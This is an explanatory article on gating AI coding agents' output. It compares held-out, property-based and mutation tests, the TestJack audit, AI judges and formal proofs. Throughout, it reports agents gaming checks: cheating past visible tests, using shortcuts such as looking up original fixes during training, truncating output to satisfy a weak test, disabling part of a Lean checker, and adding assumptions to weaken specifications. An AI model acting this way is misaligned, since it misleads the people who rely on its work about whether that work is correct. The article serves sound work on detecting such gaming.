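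Hidden tests were an unreliable way to detect cheating. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven had cheated, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test. GPT-5 did better as a judge, with one false alarm and no known misses on the problems with sound tests.

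Gabor and colleagues conclude that AI judges are highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests add very little, but the evidence for the judge is thin. The data contained only 12 confirmed cheats, four or five of them on problems with sound tests. Any cheat that every detection method missed would have counted as honest. On the problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two cheats, apparently because it had no access to the tests and classified code fitted to a wrong answer as an honest error.

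Held-out tests also do better when judged on keeping out wrong code rather than on detecting cheating. A gate should reject a program that is too slow, whatever the agent intended. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the held-out tests rejected nine of the 12 programs known to be faulty that had passed the visible tests.

Still, those nine were only about 3% of the programs that had passed the visible tests, far below the gaps on SpecBench. EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random share of the original suite, so they mostly repeated the kinds of check that the agent could see. Contest programs are also short and do one job. In a large system, features that work separately can fail when combined, which leaves much more for hidden tests to find. So a team will gain most from hidden tests that differ in kind from the visible ones. If the visible tests for `smaller` use only positive numbers,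 one hidden pair with a negative number is more useful than 100 more positive pairs.

### Inputs nobody chose by hand

A program can generate far more test inputs than a person would write. The usual tool is a fuzzer, which runs code on random or altered inputs and checks for crashes. It could run the absolute-value version of `smaller` a billion times without finding the fault, because the function never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that breaks the implicit rules of how the software should work, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

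A property-based test makes some of those rules explicit. Instead of an expected answer for each input, it has rules that every answer must satisfy:

```
for a, b in random_pairs(1000):
    r = smaller(a, b)
    assert r == a or r == b
    assert r <= a and r <= b
```

The absolute-value version breaks the last rule on about half of all random pairs, so testing ten pairs would catch it 99.9% of the time. A function that always returns 2 breaks the second-to-last rule almost immediately. Storing answers doesn't help the agent either, because the inputs change on every run.

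But an agent can exploit incomplete rules. If the only rule is that `smaller(a, b)` must equal `smaller(b, a)`, the absolute-value version passes on nearly every pair. Gabor and colleagues recall that GenProg, an early repair program, once passed a sorting task by returning an empty list, because the test checked only whether the output was in order. Random inputs also rarely hit special cases. Two random 32-bit integers are equal about once in four billion pairs, so random tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appears only when *a* equals *b*.

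When nobody can write a complete set of rules, another program can sometimes supply the expected answers. A comparison test for `smaller` would run it and Python's built-in `min` on the same random pairs and report any difference. Such tests suit work like translating a program into another language or making it faster, where the old version defines the right behaviour. However, they treat any fault in the old version as correct, and some of the differences they report are harmless, such as a reworded error message. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of SWE-bench patches that behaved differently from the official fix. Reviewers could confirm that a patch was wrong in only 28.6% of the cases they examined, and they couldn't judge most of the others.

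### Testing the tests, and testing each submission

If the agent writes tests along with its code, a gate can plant small faults, called mutants, in the changed lines and reject the submission when the tests miss too many of them. This prevents an agent from passing the gate with tests that reach a coverage target but check nothing. Meta described a related system in 2025, in which a language model plants one type of worrying fault, such as privacy leaks, and then writes tests that catch it.

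A mutation gate gives little protection against a misread request, and it can be slow. Running a 30-second test suite on each of 200 mutants takes 100 minutes, unless the tool samples the mutants or runs only the tests that reach them.

Yao and colleagues built TestJack to re-examine submissions that have already passed a benchmark's tests. It uses mutants as clues to where a submission might be wrong. One agent splits the written request into separate requirements and notes which ones the tests don't cover. It also looks for code the tests never run, signs of cheating, and mutants that survive. It then writes a test for each suspected fault and keeps the test only if the submission fails it and the benchmark's official solution passes it. Another agent compares each test with the request and discards any that check for something the request doesn't require.

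In one task, a test checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. The agent's code cut the end off the first file to make it short enough, so it was no longer a valid compressed file. TestJack proposes a test that decompresses the file.

| Benchmark | Submissions that had passed | Share that TestJack found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
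| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% |

DeepSWE's designers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones, but the tests still missed 26% of all faulty submissions, assuming that every submission that failed them was faulty. The figure for SWE-bench Verified is well below the one in five that SWE-ABS found, but Yao and colleagues tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on that benchmark. They also rejected a submission only if it violated the request, whereas SWE-ABS's tests can depend on details of the official fix.

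Looking at the submission before writing the tests made a large difference. On three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS, which writes its tests in advance, caught only 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack's full audit rejected. A cheaper version of TestJack, which audits a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4% of those rejected submissions at 15.4% of the full audit's cost. Based on those figures, the full audit cost about $9 per passing submission.

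The full audit agreed with only about half of the cheaper version's rejections, mainly because many requests were vague. TestJack tries to allow for this by not rejecting a submission for skipping an unstated requirement if most models also skip it. It attributes the omission to the request instead, and it found such requests in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

TestJack is hard to use in a merge gate mainly because it needs an official solution to confirm that each new test is right. A team that asks for a new feature has no such solution. Without one, an agent's tests can reject a lot of good code, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on SWEPatchTest. The agents in the study had never tried to pass TestJack, so the results don't show how well it would work against agents optimising to pass it.

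### Reviewers that can be fooled

An AI judge needs no official solution, and it can read the request and the code to look for requirements that nobody wrote a test for. But Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large projects than on contest problems. They compare their judge with METR's, which missed the same share of cheats (16.7%) on more complex tasks but had a false alarm rate of 4.6% instead of 1%. If an agent cheats in 100 of 10,000 changes, a judge with METR's error rates would flag about 83 of the cheats and 455 honest changes. A person would have to read more than six flagged changes, on average, to find each cheat.

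The Qwen Team's experiments in *The Verification Horizon* show how several kinds of checker fail. In one experiment, the team trained a model on bug fixes, with tests as the reward. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the trained model passed with the help of a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, in 28.57% of runs. During training, the pass rate could rise even as more of the passes relied on shortcuts, and the share of runs that passed without one fell sharply late in training. This directly supports the team's claim that a fixed check becomes less useful as models are optimised to pass it.

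The team then added a monitor that checked each run's commands, network use and edits, and penalised suspicious steps. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent searched for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. Passes that used a shortcut fell to 0.56% of runs, and passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Updating the monitor helped, but the same monitor classified the passes, so any run that used a shortcut it missed would have counted as clean.

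For web pages, the team used an AI judge that read the source code and looked at screenshots. Its ranking of eight models was close to the human ranking, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for a gate, which has to judge individual changes. When static judges like this one supplied the training reward, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that scored recordings of the page in use, with clicks and filled-in forms, avoided this problem.

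Reviewing a whole program was harder still. The team asked agents to compare programs with their specifications, then checked the agents' scores against the original projects' tests. Some agents read the code without running it. Others tested single functions and missed that the whole program was broken. Some repaired the code before grading it, or argued that a failing test didn't matter. With better instructions, the reviewing agent picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but adding more rules cut this to 59.6%.

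Claude Opus 4.7 was the best reviewer overall, but the programs it rated good enough to pass averaged only about 62% on the original tests. A gate that relied on this review alone would accept a lot of broken software.

Users can judge whether software does what they wanted, but they usually don't give clear feedback. In the team's records of 125,528 sessions with a coding assistant, 76.6% of users' follow-up replies expressed neither approval nor disapproval. User feedback also comes after the agent has done the work, so it is more useful for training than for deciding what to merge.

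### Proofs, and what they leave out

A proof can cover every input, including important ones that testing and review can miss. Proving security properties of software libraries used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs.

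The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on widely used open-source code. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) explains that the proofs are about the compiled code, which is what the computer runs. A compiler bug therefore can't invalidate them. Software turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A fuzz test tries many inputs and looks for a crash, while the corresponding proof shows that no input up to a certain size can cause one. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library.

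According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 particular test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the proofs guarantee that the programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of one Linux program on x86, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

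A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its answers are right. The absolute-value version of `smaller`, for example, would meet that specification. Claude also proved a much stronger result, that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. That proof was possible because somebody had already written down exactly what the format requires, and most software has no such document.

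It is very hard to get an invalid proof past a sound checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsense proof, because the checker will reject it and make the agent try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. The gate still has to control the checker's settings, or an agent can switch off part of the checker, as one did in Lean.

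An agent that can't fake a proof may still be able to change what it has to prove. If it adds the assumption that both inputs are positive, it can validly prove that the absolute-value version of `smaller` is correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, write in *The proof is in the spec* that proofs have become easier to produce, which has moved the bottleneck to specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but isn't reassured just by hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things. So somebody other than the agent has to approve both the specification and its assumptions.

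### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Wrong code or tests it catches | What an agent could still exploit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | stored answers, and features that fail together | inputs that the hidden tests also omit, or detailed feedback | writing the tests and replacing them as they wear out |
| Property-based tests | faults on common kinds of input | incomplete rules and rare inputs | stating the rules |
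| Comparison tests | differences from a trusted program | faults in the trusted program | obtaining that program and sorting out harmless differences |
| Mutation gate | tests that check too little | tests that expect the code's own wrong answers | running the tests on many mutants |
| Tests written for each submission | faults specific to that submission | vague requests and whatever the auditor overlooks | about $9 per submission in TestJack, plus a trusted solution |
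| AI judge | special cases and missing requirements | a preference for long or persuasive work | human time spent on false alarms |
| Formal proof | any violation of the specification | a weak specification or a convenient assumption | writing and checking the specification |

Property-based tests are probably the best place to start for code with simple rules, because they take few resources to run and an agent can't pass them by storing answers. Held-out tests of combined features are more useful for large programs whose behaviour is hard to reduce to rules. Proofs are easiest to justify where a crash or security hole would be very expensive, or where a precise standard already exists.

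Combining several kinds of check helps less if they all depend on the same reading of the request. If one agent writes the code, the hidden tests, the properties and the formal specification, all four can contain the same mistake. One example from the person who made the request, such as an expected result of −7 for the pair −7 and 3, can expose it.
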